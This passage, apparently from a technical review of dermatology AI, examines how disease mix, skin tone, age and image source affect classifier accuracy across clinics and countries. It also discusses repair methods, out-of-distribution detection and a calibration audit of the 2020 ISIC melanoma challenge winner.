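| As at Stanford | 78.9% | 73.6% | 70.7% |

If disease mix fully explained the drop in accuracy at Stanford, giving the familiar cases Stanford's mix should have lowered accuracy to about 73%, but it fell only to 78.9%. On clinic photographs, accuracy was 9.0 points lower at Stanford. The change in disease mix accounts for 3.7 points if we adjust the familiar cases and 10.0 if we adjust the Stanford cases. Some of this discrepancy may be chance, since several of these figures are uncertain by four or five points. But the diseases more common at Stanford may also have been harder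 to recognise there than in the familiar cases, for example because the Stanford infections included rarer kinds or looked different.

### Four ways to repair the classifier

Rikhye and colleagues then tried four repairs. The second and third each required at least as much information about Stanford's patients as the one before. The fourth instead reduced the amount of computing needed.

The simplest was to recalibrate the scores. The classifier turns its raw score z for each condition k into a probability:

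probability of condition k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

T is called the temperature. Using one temperature for every condition would not change their order, so it could not affect top-3 accuracy. The team instead learned a temperature for each disease category, which can change the order. For example, suppose eczema has a raw score of 2.0 and ringworm has 1.8. If T is 1 for inflammatory diseases and 0.8 for infections, eczema stays at 2.0 and ringworm moves ahead of it with an adjusted score of 1.8 / 0.8 = 2.25.

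For the next repair, they resampled the original training cases to match Stanford's disease mix, retrained the whole classifier and recalibrated its scores. This added no Stanford images to the training set. They then tried adding some, drawing on a fifth of the Stanford cases and favouring conditions that were less common in the original training data. Finally, they used the same added cases but retrained only the last layer. They tested every version on the other four fifths of the Stanford cases:

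| Top-3 accuracy | Clinic photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibrated scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrained on resampled data and recalibrated | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Retrained with randomly chosen Stanford cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrained with Stanford cases of scarcer conditions | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Same added cases, last layer only | 84.8% | 83.4% |
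| Stanford dermatologists | 77.8% | 86.8% |

Recalibrating the last two versions as well raised their accuracy by another one to three points. The classifier then did better than the Stanford dermatologists on clinic photographs and slightly worse on patients' photographs.

The randomly chosen cases are a useful control because they came from the same clinics and cameras as the cases of scarcer conditions. On clinic photographs, training on the random cases raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, compared with 11.1 for the scarcer conditions. This is better evidence than the regression that missing diseases matter, because the team changed the training cases and measured the result. On patients' photographs, the choice of cases made a difference of only three points, which could be chance.

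Recalibration may be harder to apply than Rikhye and colleagues suggest. They say it requires only the expected disease frequencies, but they learned the temperatures from a fifth of the Stanford cases, which already had diagnoses. A clinic that knows its disease frequencies but has no labelled cases might gain less.

Retraining only the last layer of Google's classifier worked as well as retraining all of it. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments with HAM10000, however, changing the mix of training images had much less effect when they retrained only the last layer. The results may differ because Google's classifier had already trained on a wide range of diseases, so its earlier layers computed features that could separate many of them.

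### What the result on skin type can show

The breakdown by skin type appears in the preprint, *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024). Its tables list only 63 patients with types V and VI, 53 of them with clinic photographs and ten with their own. These are the results for clinic photographs:

| Skin type | Patients | Classifier | Stanford dermatologists |
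|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 587 | 66.8% (63.3–70.1) | 74.5% (71.1–77.8) |
| III–IV | 548 | 65.6% (61.8–69.2) | 77.7% (74.1–81.0) |
| V–VI | 53 | 62.3% (49.0–74.4) | 80.0% (67.0–89.6) |

All the classifier's figures here are below its overall 73.6%, probably because the team removed most eczema cases to make room for rarer diseases, then gave those that remained extra weight in the overall figure but not in the breakdown.

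The classifier's accuracy was 4.5 percentage points lower on skin types V and VI than on types I and II. Assuming the two groups are independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 18 points lower to 9 points higher. With samples of this size, the true gap would have to be about 19 points to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For patients' own photographs, the interval for accuracy on types V and VI alone runs from 35% to 97%. The finding of no association is therefore compatible with either no effect of skin tone or a serious one.

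The dermatologists were more accurate on darker skin, while the classifier was less accurate, so the dermatologists' lead grew from about 8 points on types I and II to 12 on types III and IV and 18 on types V and VI. The darkest group had only 53 patients, so chance could easily produce this pattern. Still, the pattern suggests that the classifier's lower accuracy on dark skin was not due to harder cases.

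The regression could also understate the effect of skin tone because it adjusted for how much the three reference dermatologists agreed. If dark skin makes a disease harder to identify from a photograph, it may cause both disagreement among dermatologists and errors by the classifier. Adjusting for the disagreement would then remove some of the effect.

Google's classifier also had information that many others lack, because estimated skin type was one of the 25 answers it received. The answers change how it uses the photographs:

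combined features = α(answers) × image features + β(answers)

The classifier learned to compute two lists of numbers, α and β, from the answers, so it could give the same feature more weight on type VI skin than on type II. This may have helped it perform evenly, and the result may therefore not apply to a program that receives only a photograph.

The classifier was graded against three reference dermatologists who had no systematic biopsy results, so it could be marked correct for repeating their mistakes. Top-3 accuracy also counts a missed melanoma the same as a missed case of acne. Neither version of the paper reports sensitivity for cancer by skin type, so the study does not contradict the Stanford audit, in which two of the three classifiers missed far more cancers on dark skin than on light skin.

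Rikhye and colleagues report that adding cases of scarcer conditions did not change how evenly the classifier performed across groups, but the table behind this statement is probably wrong. It lists 22 results for the repaired classifier, by age, sex and skin type, and in all 22 the upper end of the confidence interval is identical to the dermatologists' in an earlier table. Most of the accuracies are also within a point or two of the dermatologists'. Most likely, someone mixed up the two sets of figures. If so, the effect of the repair on dark-skinned patients is unknown.

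The preprint's abstract called disease mix the main source of errors, rather than demographics or how the photographs were taken. The published version says only that disease mix contributes to the gap. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) still repeats the stronger claim, citing the study as identifying disease mix, rather than image quality, as the primary source of such errors for dermatology AI.

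### A public test with less familiar diseases

Outsiders cannot repeat the Google study because neither the classifier nor the patient data are public. Kunwor and colleagues therefore used public models and data, and chose diseases that differed much more from the training data. They compared four networks. One was a cancer classifier they trained on HAM10000 and the ISIC 2019 images. DermLIP and MONET had been trained on skin images paired with text, and DINOv3 on ordinary pictures with no special focus on skin.

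They ran each image through all four networks without changing the networks' weights, and kept the list of numbers each network computes before giving a diagnosis (its "frozen features"). They then trained a simple formula, a logistic regression, to predict the diagnosis from that list. If the formula does badly, the list probably lacks the information needed to tell the diseases apart, or holds it in a form that is hard to use.

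The team measured balanced accuracy on eight classes of growths from the cancer collections, and on seven broad categories in SCIN, where most of the volunteers' photographs show other kinds of disease. To measure the effect of skin tone, they used DDI, the biopsied lesions from the Stanford audit, and took the difference between the skin-type groups with the highest and lowest balanced accuracy:

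| Balanced accuracy | Cancer classifier | DermLIP | MONET | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer collections | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| SCIN | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Skin-tone gap on DDI | 0.14 (0.03–0.28) | 0.14 (0.03–0.26) | 0.10 (0.02–0.20) | 0.18 (0.05–0.31) |

The cancer classifier's balanced accuracy dropped by 0.41, about three times its skin-tone gap. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the change in disease had a larger effect than skin tone in every model. But DermLIP's drop was only slightly larger than its skin-tone gap (0.16 versus 0.14), and DINOv3's was slightly smaller (0.16 versus 0.18).

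These comparisons also mix tasks of different difficulty. Guessing scores 0.125 with eight classes, 0.143 with seven and 0.5 with two, so a gap of 0.14 covers much more of the available range on DDI than on SCIN. Kunwor and colleagues list this as a limitation. One way to adjust for it is to rescale each result so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1:

rescaled accuracy = (balanced accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

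| Rescaled accuracy | Cancer classifier | DermLIP | MONET | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall from cancer collections to SCIN | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Skin-tone gap on DDI | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

After rescaling, the change of disease clearly outweighs skin tone only for the cancer classifier. The results don't show that skin tone matters more for DermLIP or DINOv3, because the four measured skin-tone gaps, which range from 0.10 to 0.18, are hard to distinguish from noise. Each group had 55 to 77 test images, and only about a quarter of DDI's images show cancers. If a model's true balanced accuracy were about 0.6 in all three groups, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 0.12 between the best and worst groups.

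A gap defined as the maximum minus the minimum cannot be negative, so its confidence interval will nearly always lie above zero, even if there is no true difference. The interval from 0.03 to 0.28 is therefore not evidence that the cancer classifier has a skin-tone gap, but its upper end is too high to rule out a large one. The cancer classifier did worst on the lightest skin-tone group and DINOv3 did worst on the darkest, as one would expect if much of the variation were random.

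The comparison does not isolate the effect of disease either. The cancer collections consist mostly of dermoscopic images and SCIN of ordinary photographs, so the cancer classifier was tested on new diseases and a new type of image at the same time. SCIN's labels are also less certain, because dermatologists made them from the volunteers' submissions. DDI has many more uncommon cancers on dark skin than on light skin, so a performance gap between skin tones there can partly reflect disease mix.

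### Neighbour purity

The most convincing part of the study is a direct test of the features. For each image, Kunwor and colleagues found the ten images with the most similar lists of numbers and counted how many had the same diagnosis or category. The average share that matched is called neighbour purity. If a network has learned to represent eczema and fungal infection differently, an eczema image's neighbours should mostly be other eczema images.

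Purity is high by chance if one category is very common, so the researchers subtracted the purity that random neighbours would give, which is the sum of the squared shares of all categories. For example, if three categories make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the images, random neighbours would give a purity of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A measured purity of 0.44 would be 0.06 above chance.

On the cancer collections, the cancer classifier's purity was 0.42 above chance, the highest of the four networks. On SCIN it was only 0.06 above chance, compared with 0.23 for DermLIP, 0.16 for DINOv3 and 0.14 for MONET. So the cancer classifier's features hardly distinguished eczema from other conditions, in addition to its having no output labelled "eczema". Kunwor and colleagues suggest that training a network to separate melanomas from moles discards details it would need for other diseases.

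The cancer classifier may have done much worse than the other three networks partly because the type of image was unfamiliar to it. It had trained mainly on dermoscopic images, whereas DINOv3 had trained on ordinary photographs. The networks also differ in design, amount of training data and number of features they produce. But all four were tested on the same SCIN images with the same labels, so differences in the number of classes or the quality of the labels cannot explain the gap.

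The features also limited how much a few local examples could help. With ten labelled images per category, DermLIP's balanced accuracy on SCIN was 0.41 and the cancer classifier's was 0.19. This fits the Google result, in which retraining the last layer was enough for a network that had already learned from many diseases. The difference also suggests that a clinic with few labelled images should start from a broadly trained model.

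### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Skin tone and disease vary together across the world. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Global, regional and national burden of skin and subcutaneous diseases*, found that infections still dominate skin disease in the least developed regions, while inflammatory conditions have overtaken them in richer ones. Their analysis excludes skin cancer. *Worldwide trends and future projections of fungal skin disease burden* estimates 47,245 new fungal skin infections per 100,000 people in Ethiopia in 2021, the highest rate of any country, and 8,401 in the United States, the lowest. Skin cancer has the opposite pattern, at least within the United States. According to *Cancer prevalence in the United States*, 4.7% of White adults and 0.3% of Hispanic adults reported having had a skin cancer diagnosis in 2023, with still lower rates among Black and Asian adults.

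A developer who trains on cancer images from light-skinned patients and sells the product in Ethiopia therefore changes both at once. Suppose that a classifier has the following accuracies:

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on inflammatory disease | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on infections | 50% | 30% |
| Infections as a share of cases | 10% | 40% |
| Total accuracy | 77% | 60% |

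The total gap is 17 points. If the dark-skinned patients had the same disease mix as the light-skinned patients, the classifier's accuracy on them would be 75%, and disease mix would seem to explain 15 of the 17 points. If the light-skinned patients instead had the disease mix of the dark-skinned patients, accuracy on them would be 68%, and disease mix would seem to explain nine points. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the classifier is especially poor at recognising infections on dark skin, so part of the gap depends on both disease and skin tone. The two ways of matching cases in the Google study gave different results for a similar reason, although that study compared sources of cases rather than skin tones.

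Neither study could measure such a combined effect. The Google study had too few dark-skinned patients to divide by disease, and Kunwor and colleagues note that they measured skin tone and disease in separate collections.

Early field tests in Africa have the same difficulty. In *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* (2023), Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues tested Skin Image Search and attributed its low accuracy mainly to a lack of dark skin in the training data, an estimated 5–10% of the images. But fungal infections made up 33 of their 123 test images, and the program identified none of them. Leaving those images out raises its accuracy only from 17% to 23%, still far below the 69.9% that the company had reported, so fungal disease alone does not explain the gap. The rest of the gap could be due to skin tone, other unfamiliar diseases or errors in the reference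 diagnoses, which came from general practitioners.

A World Health Organization app tested in Kenya did better. Carrion, Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues (2025) collected 605 photographs and found the app 80% accurate for diseases with more training pictures (*OP44 Artificial Intelligence-Based Mobile Health Technology For Improved Access To Dermatological Care*). More than 90% of the images in the app's photo library show skin types IV to VI, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for skin-related neglected tropical diseases (skin NTDs)*. The app seems to have covered both skin tone and local diseases well, so it is unclear which mattered more to its success.

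Matching patients by disease would not remove every effect of skin tone. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* compared dermatologists' annotations of light and dark skin with the same disease. The odds that an annotator recorded redness were about a sixth as high on dark skin (odds ratio 0.17, interval 0.08–0.23). Redness is one of the signs that Google's classifier receives as an answer. If doctors record it this unevenly in practice, the classifier will receive different information about light-skinned and dark-skinned patients with the same disease.

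Jones and Glocker argue that no dataset can settle such questions by itself, because different causal explanations can fit the same data equally well. Researchers have to use outside knowledge, for example about how doctors made the labels. Better data would still narrow the possibilities. A study would need about 700 patients in each group to measure the difference in top-3 accuracy between light and dark skin to within five percentage points, and more if it also compared individual diseases.

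Developers can decide which images to collect without waiting for that study. The Google experiment shows that a few hundred well-chosen cases can close much of a disease gap, and neither study gives a reason to take those cases from light-skinned patients. For a product meant for East Africa, images of ringworm and scabies on dark skin would help with both disease mix and skin tone.

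## A classifier that was even in the United States and uneven in Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues at Google showed that a classifier that works equally well for every group of patients in one place may not do so in another. Their classifier was almost equally accurate for adults of all ages in the United States, but in Colombia its accuracy was about 13 percentage points lower for the oldest patients than for the youngest adults.

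### The same classifier in two countries

The classifier chooses among 26 common skin conditions and a 27th category for everything else. It takes one to six clinical photographs and the patient's age and sex. Its 12,024 training cases came from a service that diagnosed adults remotely from photographs, with 17 sites in two US states. Schrouff and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They averaged the copies' top-3 accuracy on further US cases and on cases from a similar service in Colombia:

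| Age | US cases | US accuracy | Colombian cases | Colombian accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 563 | 88.5% | 314 | 81.9% |
| 30–44 | 548 | 88.4% | 340 | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 619 | 88.9% | 419 | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 194 | 87.8% | 226 | 69.0% |
| All | 1,924 | 88.5% | 1,843 | 79.4% |

The largest gap in accuracy between adult age groups was 1.05 points in the United States and 12.86 points in Colombia. Accuracy was 7 points lower in Colombia than in the United States for the youngest adults and 19 points lower for the oldest. On top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring condition, the oldest group had the best results of any age group in the United States (55.5%) and the worst in Colombia (38.2%).

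The gap between the youngest and oldest adults was probably wider in Colombia than in the United States, but how much wider is uncertain. The estimated difference is about 12 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 21 if the groups are treated as independent samples. The US test also had too few patients over 65 to rule out a gap of about six points there.

The Colombian total includes 544 children, an age group missing from the training data. Top-3 accuracy for them was 85.3%, higher than for any group of adults. A gap in training data therefore doesn't always lower accuracy. The children may have had conditions that were easier to recognise.

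Accuracy for men and women differed by about one point in both countries. The main analysis covers only age and sex, but an appendix briefly checks skin type. The largest difference between skin-type groups was 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia. Only 53 of the US patients and 131 of the Colombian patients had skin types V or VI, and Schrouff and colleagues warn against relying on these results. The study is good evidence that a gap can appear in a new country, but it can't show whether skin-tone gaps usually stay the same.

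Another test used 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. Accuracy was 87.5% for patients aged 18 to 29 and 66.2% for those over 65. The sample is too large for chance to explain this 21-point gap.

### Testing what had changed

To find out why the gap appeared, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing directly influences another. It contains the patient's age and sex (A), the diagnosis (Y) and the images (X). Age and sex influence which diseases people get and how their skin looks, and the disease influences the images:

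A → Y, A → X, Y → X

They then added a variable for country, S, which is 0 for the United States and 1 for Colombia. An arrow from S to A means the patients differ between the countries (a demographic shift), an arrow from S to Y means the diagnoses differ (a label shift), and an arrow from S to X means the images differ (a covariate shift). They tested for each arrow separately.

Nothing else in the graph influences age or sex, so the team could compare them directly. The median age was 40 in the United States and 44 in Colombia, and the proportions of men and women were similar.

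Comparing diagnoses directly would have been misleading, because an older population has different diseases anyway. The team therefore weighted the cases to give both countries the same mix of ages and sexes:

weight of a case = 1 / (share of cases in its country with the same age and sex)

For example, suppose that 80 of 100 US patients are young and 20 are old, while Colombia has 50 of each. A disease affects 10% of young people and 30% of old people in both countries. Its raw frequency is 14% in the United States and 20% in Colombia. The US weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for young patients and 1/0.2 = 5 for old ones, which gives a weighted frequency of:

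(8 × 1.25 + 6 × 5) / (80 × 1.25 + 20 × 5) = 40/200 = 20%

The two countries now match, so the test correctly finds no arrow from S to Y. In the real data, some combinations of characteristics were rare, so the team estimated the weights with a small model that predicted the country from a patient's age and sex. They repeated the comparison on random resamples of the data and used a stricter significance threshold because they were testing 27 categories. Three categories still differed between the countries.

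For the image test, the team weighted cases to balance diagnosis as well as age and sex. Photographs contain too many numbers to compare one by one, so the team summarised each case by the output of a diagnostic model trained on the US data. These outputs also differed significantly between the two countries. One visible difference was the number of photographs per case. Among women over 65 with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median was three in the United States and five in Colombia, although this comparison included only 18 Colombian cases.

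The patients, diagnoses and images had therefore all changed. The tests also gave sensible results when the team knew the right answer. When the team compared US data with itself, between 2% and 8.5% of tests found a false difference, close to the intended 5%. When the team removed younger acne patients from one sample, the tests found changes in age and acne but not in the images.

The method can show what differs between two countries, but not how much each difference contributes to the age gap. It can also miss a difference, especially in a small sample or if the diagnostic model's output doesn't reflect it. Two of the three tests need diagnosed cases from the new country, so a developer who wants to run them before release has to collect some first. The graph is also a simplification, because dermatologists made many of the diagnoses by looking at the images.

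### When equal results carry over

Schrouff and colleagues also set out conditions under which a result from one place holds in another. Let V be the information the classifier receives, here the photographs, age and sex. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". Two of the conditions matter most here:

- **Y ⊥ S | V.** The chance of an error on a given input stays the same. Two patients with the same photographs, age and sex must be equally likely to have each disease, whichever country they live in. This fails if a disease is more common in one of the countries, because the same picture is then more likely to show that disease there.
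- **V ⊥ S | Y, A.** Gaps between groups in error rates, such as the share of cancers missed, stay the same. A given disease in patients of a given age and sex must produce the same range of photographs in both countries. The disease itself can be more common in one of them.

Neither condition is enough to preserve a group's total accuracy, which also depends on the diseases its members have:

accuracy in group a = Σ (share of group a with disease y) × (accuracy on disease y in group a)

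The second condition keeps the accuracies in this sum constant. The shares stay constant only if Y ⊥ S | A, which means people of the same age and sex have the same mix of diseases in both countries. The tests gave evidence against all three conditions in Colombia.

A change in disease mix can create a gap without any change in how well the classifier recognises each disease. Suppose that its accuracy is 90% on one disease and 60% on another, for patients of every age:

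| | Young patients | Old patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 80/20 mix: 84% | 80/20 mix: 84% | 0 points |
| Abroad | 80/20 mix: 84% | 40/60 mix: 72% | 12 points |

For the old patients abroad, the overall rate is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%. Breaking down the results at home by age would show no problem, but breaking them down by disease would show the 60% rate. A developer who also knew the disease frequencies abroad could predict the 12-point gap without any images from there.

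Such a prediction would probably have been incomplete for Colombia. Among women over 65, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US data, while actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch caused by sun damage, was more common in the Colombian data. But the relation between age and accuracy also differed between countries for the same disease. For seborrheic keratosis, accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States. The larger Australian data set has the same pattern, with a 32-point gap between age groups for this disease, compared with 4 points in the United States. Matching the disease mix, as Google later did with its classifier at Stanford, would correct for differences in how common each disease is, but not for differences in how accuracy varies with age within a disease.

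### Two repairs that failed elsewhere

Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian and New Zealand cases to the training data, roughly doubling its size. The overall difference in accuracy between the home test and Colombia shrank, but the largest age gap in Colombia was still 11.4 points. This figure appears to be for top-1 accuracy, in which case the gap had barely changed from 11.5 points. Adding the Australian cases, which came from cancer clinics, also created a new mismatch with Colombia in how common cancers were.

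The other repair adjusted a model's predictions to equalise error rates between age groups. The team tested it on a different task, predicting long stays in intensive care. Before the repair, the accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both general and heart units. It fell to 0.8 in the general units, which had supplied the training data, but rose to 11.4 in the heart units. A repair fitted to one group of patients can therefore make results less equal for another.

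### Models that differ only in the random seed

Even within one country, a good average result doesn't show how well a model performs on each group. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on other data. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions and no basis for choosing among them. In a neural network, the random seed can determine which solution training reaches.

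They trained ten copies of a Google skin classifier with different random starting weights for fine-tuning, then measured top-1 accuracy by skin type. The copies differed more within some skin types than they did overall. Small groups vary more by chance, so the team shuffled the skin-type labels many times and checked how often random groups of the same size produced as much variation:

| Skin type | Cases | p-value |
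|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the results for type IV skin varied more than chance would easily explain. With four independent tests, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call the results exploratory. Their evidence is stronger for eye disease. The performance of ten copies of a model that detects diabetic damage in photographs of the retina varied more on images from an unfamiliar camera than on the standard test (p = 0.007). The seed could therefore plausibly affect how evenly a skin classifier performs, but this has not been established. A developer who retrains a model should repeat the subgroup tests, even if the training data has not changed.

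Underspecification differs from what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, in which the training data rewards the wrong pattern. If doctors draw ink around suspicious moles, training pushes every copy to treat ink as a sign of cancer. Variation between copies therefore suggests underspecification rather than a structural failure, which would tend to affect them all.

The Colombian result looks structural. Schrouff and colleagues' ten copies of the classifier differed by only about two points in accuracy on the oldest patients in both countries, while the average fell by 19 points, so choosing a different copy would not have solved the problem.

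### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

A new clinic usually has plenty of images before it has reliable diagnoses for them. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) try to predict a classifier's accuracy from its scores on such images. The basic method averages the classifier's confidence, which is the score it gave the diagnosis it chose. If the average is 0.78, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

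Neural networks are often overconfident, so the method first uses diagnosed cases from the classifier's home setting to adjust its confidence scores. It adjusts them separately for each diagnosis until average confidence matches actual accuracy. A single adjustment for all diagnoses might leave the network overconfident about common diseases and underconfident about rare ones. The final version combines several measures of confidence.

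Li and colleagues tested the method on a skin classifier trained on HAM10000 and applied to seven other collections, and on 190 sets of artificially degraded everyday pictures. Across the three tasks, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. Its sensitivity estimates were off by an average of 15.8 points, too large an error for deciding whether a cancer detector is safe. That average includes a difficult task with 100 classes. On a task with ten classes, the error was 9.5 points.

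The method works best when only the imaging equipment or procedure changes. It assumes that patients are similar in both places and that doctors label diseases in the same way. The Colombian data violated at least the first assumption. Suppose a classifier labels 100 lesions in each of two countries as seborrheic keratosis, with an average adjusted confidence of 0.8 in both. The method would estimate that 80% of these labels are correct in each country, even if 80 are correct in the first and only 50 in the second. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method can avoid this problem without further assumptions, and recommend checking a small sample of diagnosed cases if the change between settings may be severe.

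A sample large enough to check overall accuracy may be too small to detect a gap between groups. A clinic would need roughly 195 diagnosed cases in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 82% and 70%, which is about the size of the Colombian age gap.

Alloula and colleagues' separation measure helps predict which groups depend most on the mix of training images, but not how accurate a model will be at a new clinic. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes a way to find groups with poor results when records lack details such as age. A simple version of the method worked slightly better than the full one on eye images from the original source, but the full version did better on images from a handheld camera, with a balanced accuracy of 69.1% compared with 66.8%. Results on images from the original source can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a method for finding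 these groups.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another safeguard is out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise images unlike the training data so that a doctor can assess them instead. Attia and Mukherjee tested this on 100 images of dark skin from the ISIC archive, half of them melanomas, using melanoma classifiers trained on HAM10000. Their detector measures how well the main patterns in the training images can reconstruct the numbers a network computes from a new image. They set its threshold to flag 5% of familiar images, and it flagged 37 of the 100 images of dark skin.

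The results below are for a classifier trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions (1,548 images in total) and one trained on all 6,998 training images. The last column follows from the other two:

| Correct answers | All 100 images | 63 not flagged | 37 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training set | 64 | 51 (81%) | 13 (35%) |
| Full training set | 82 | 54 (86%) | 28 (76%) |

The detector was useful for the first classifier because most of the errors were on flagged images. But the second classifier was right on 28 of the same 37 images, so most of them could be classified with the data available. This weakens Attia and Mukherjee's argument that a model can't fairly be blamed for failing on images so different from its training data. Reporting only the 81% would also leave out the patients whom the classifier served worst. In a clinic, flagging would protect them only if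 a doctor were available to see them.

Detectors can also miss unfamiliar features that make a classifier less accurate. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained skin classifiers on ISIC images without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 detectors on images that had them. Most detectors worked better when the ink or chart was close in colour to a skin lesion. One common method had a 31.5% higher AUC for red ink than for black ink. The classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points on images with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink.

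That method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the training average. In simplified form:

distance² = Σ (difference from the average in direction k)² / (variance of the training images in direction k)

A difference of 4 adds 16 to the sum if the variance is 1, but only 1 if the variance is 16. Anthony and colleagues found that changes in ink colour tended to fall in directions with high variance, where the formula gives them less weight. Removing the directions most sensitive to colour made detection more even. They didn't test skin tone, so it's unclear whether detectors overlook unfamiliar skin colours for the same reason.

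Training a network to ignore differences between image sources can also prevent detectors from picking out images by source. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, studied skin classifiers trained to hide whether an image came from ISIC or from PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian smartphone collection. CDANN, one of the methods in the Stanford audit, uses the same idea. Five distance-based detectors had AUCs of 0.40 to 0.42 for picking out the smartphone pictures, so they tended to rate them as more typical than the ISIC test images.

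The networks' features still differed between the two sources. Simple classifiers that Tran trained on those features told the sources apart with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.81. A clinic could run a similar test on its own images before it has any diagnoses, because the test requires only the source of each image. A high AUC would show that the clinic's images differ from the training data, but not whether the dermatology classifier makes more errors on them.

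## The winner of the 2020 melanoma challenge: calibration and stress tests

In 2020 the organisers of the ISIC archive held a contest to detect melanoma in dermoscopic images. They ranked 3,308 teams by AUC, which does not measure calibration. The winning team trained 18 networks, ranked the test images by each network's score and averaged the ranks (Ha, Liu and Liu, 2020, *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble*). The resulting scores were not meant as probabilities. A score of 0.9 means that an image ranked near the top, not that 90% of such lesions are melanomas.

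In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) audited the winner, the second- and third-placed models, and a simple baseline network. They compared AUC between patient groups and then checked calibration separately.

### AUC by sex and age

The first test used the contest's own test set, which came from six centres in Europe, the United States and Australia and has no skin type labels:

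| | Images | Melanomas | Winner | Second | Third | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,982 | 261 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.953 | 0.866 |
| Women | 4,727 | 90 | 0.946 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.872 |
| Men | 6,255 | 171 | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.863 |
| Under 50 | 5,306 | 67 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 0.949 | 0.862 |
| 50 and over | 5,676 | 194 | 0.951 | 0.952 | 0.949 | 0.867 |

The top three models look interchangeable by AUC, and no model's AUC differed significantly between women and men in either age group. But at a threshold that catches 95% of the melanomas, the winner raised 3,157 false alarms and the third-placed model 2,294. At that threshold, the third-placed model also missed about eight of the 90 melanomas in women and five of the 171 in men, although its AUCs were 0.952 for women and 0.953 for men. Chance could explain the difference in missed melanomas, but comparing the AUCs would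 not reveal it.

The second test used 603 lesions that dermatologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had biopsied to rule out melanoma, of which 95 were melanomas. The winner's AUC fell to 0.850 and the second-placed model's to 0.819. The third-placed model had been the best on the contest images, but its AUC fell to 0.704, slightly below the baseline's 0.735. Dominique and colleagues suspect that this model had overfitted to the contest data.

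The winner's drop in AUC probably reflects harder lesions more than a new clinic. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), who collected the 603 images, found in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* that the winner's AUC was also only 0.854 on the contest images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The clinic, Memorial Sloan Kettering, was not entirely new either, since it had supplied some of the contest images.

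### A threshold that held overall

The audit's figures by skin type contain errors. For example, they credit two models with finding 89% of the 16 melanomas on type I skin, which is impossible because 14 of 16 is 88% and 15 of 16 is 94%. The discussion also describes the winner as significantly weaker on type I than on type II, while the audit's own table shows a higher AUC on type I in all four comparisons, none of them close to significant. The original study is a better source for the winner's results. Marchetti and colleagues had fixed the threshold in advance at the score that gave 95% sensitivity on the contest images:

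| | Lesions | Melanomas | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 603 | 95 | 97% | 37% | 0.858 |
| Women | 324 | 32 | 94% | 41% | 0.806 |
| Men | 279 | 63 | 98% | 32% | 0.877 |
| Under 65 | 349 | 36 | 97% | 46% | 0.867 |
| 65 and over | 254 | 59 | 97% | 24% | 0.829 |
| Head and neck | 66 | 20 | 95% | 17% | 0.863 |
| Torso | 288 | 35 | 97% | 45% | 0.858 |
| Type I | 46 | 16 | 88% | 20% | 0.746 |
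| Type II | 333 | 57 | 98% | 32% | 0.872 |
| Type III | 202 | 19 | 100% | 48% | 0.844 |
| Type IV | 22 | 3 | 100% | 47% | 0.965 |
| Types V–VI | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |

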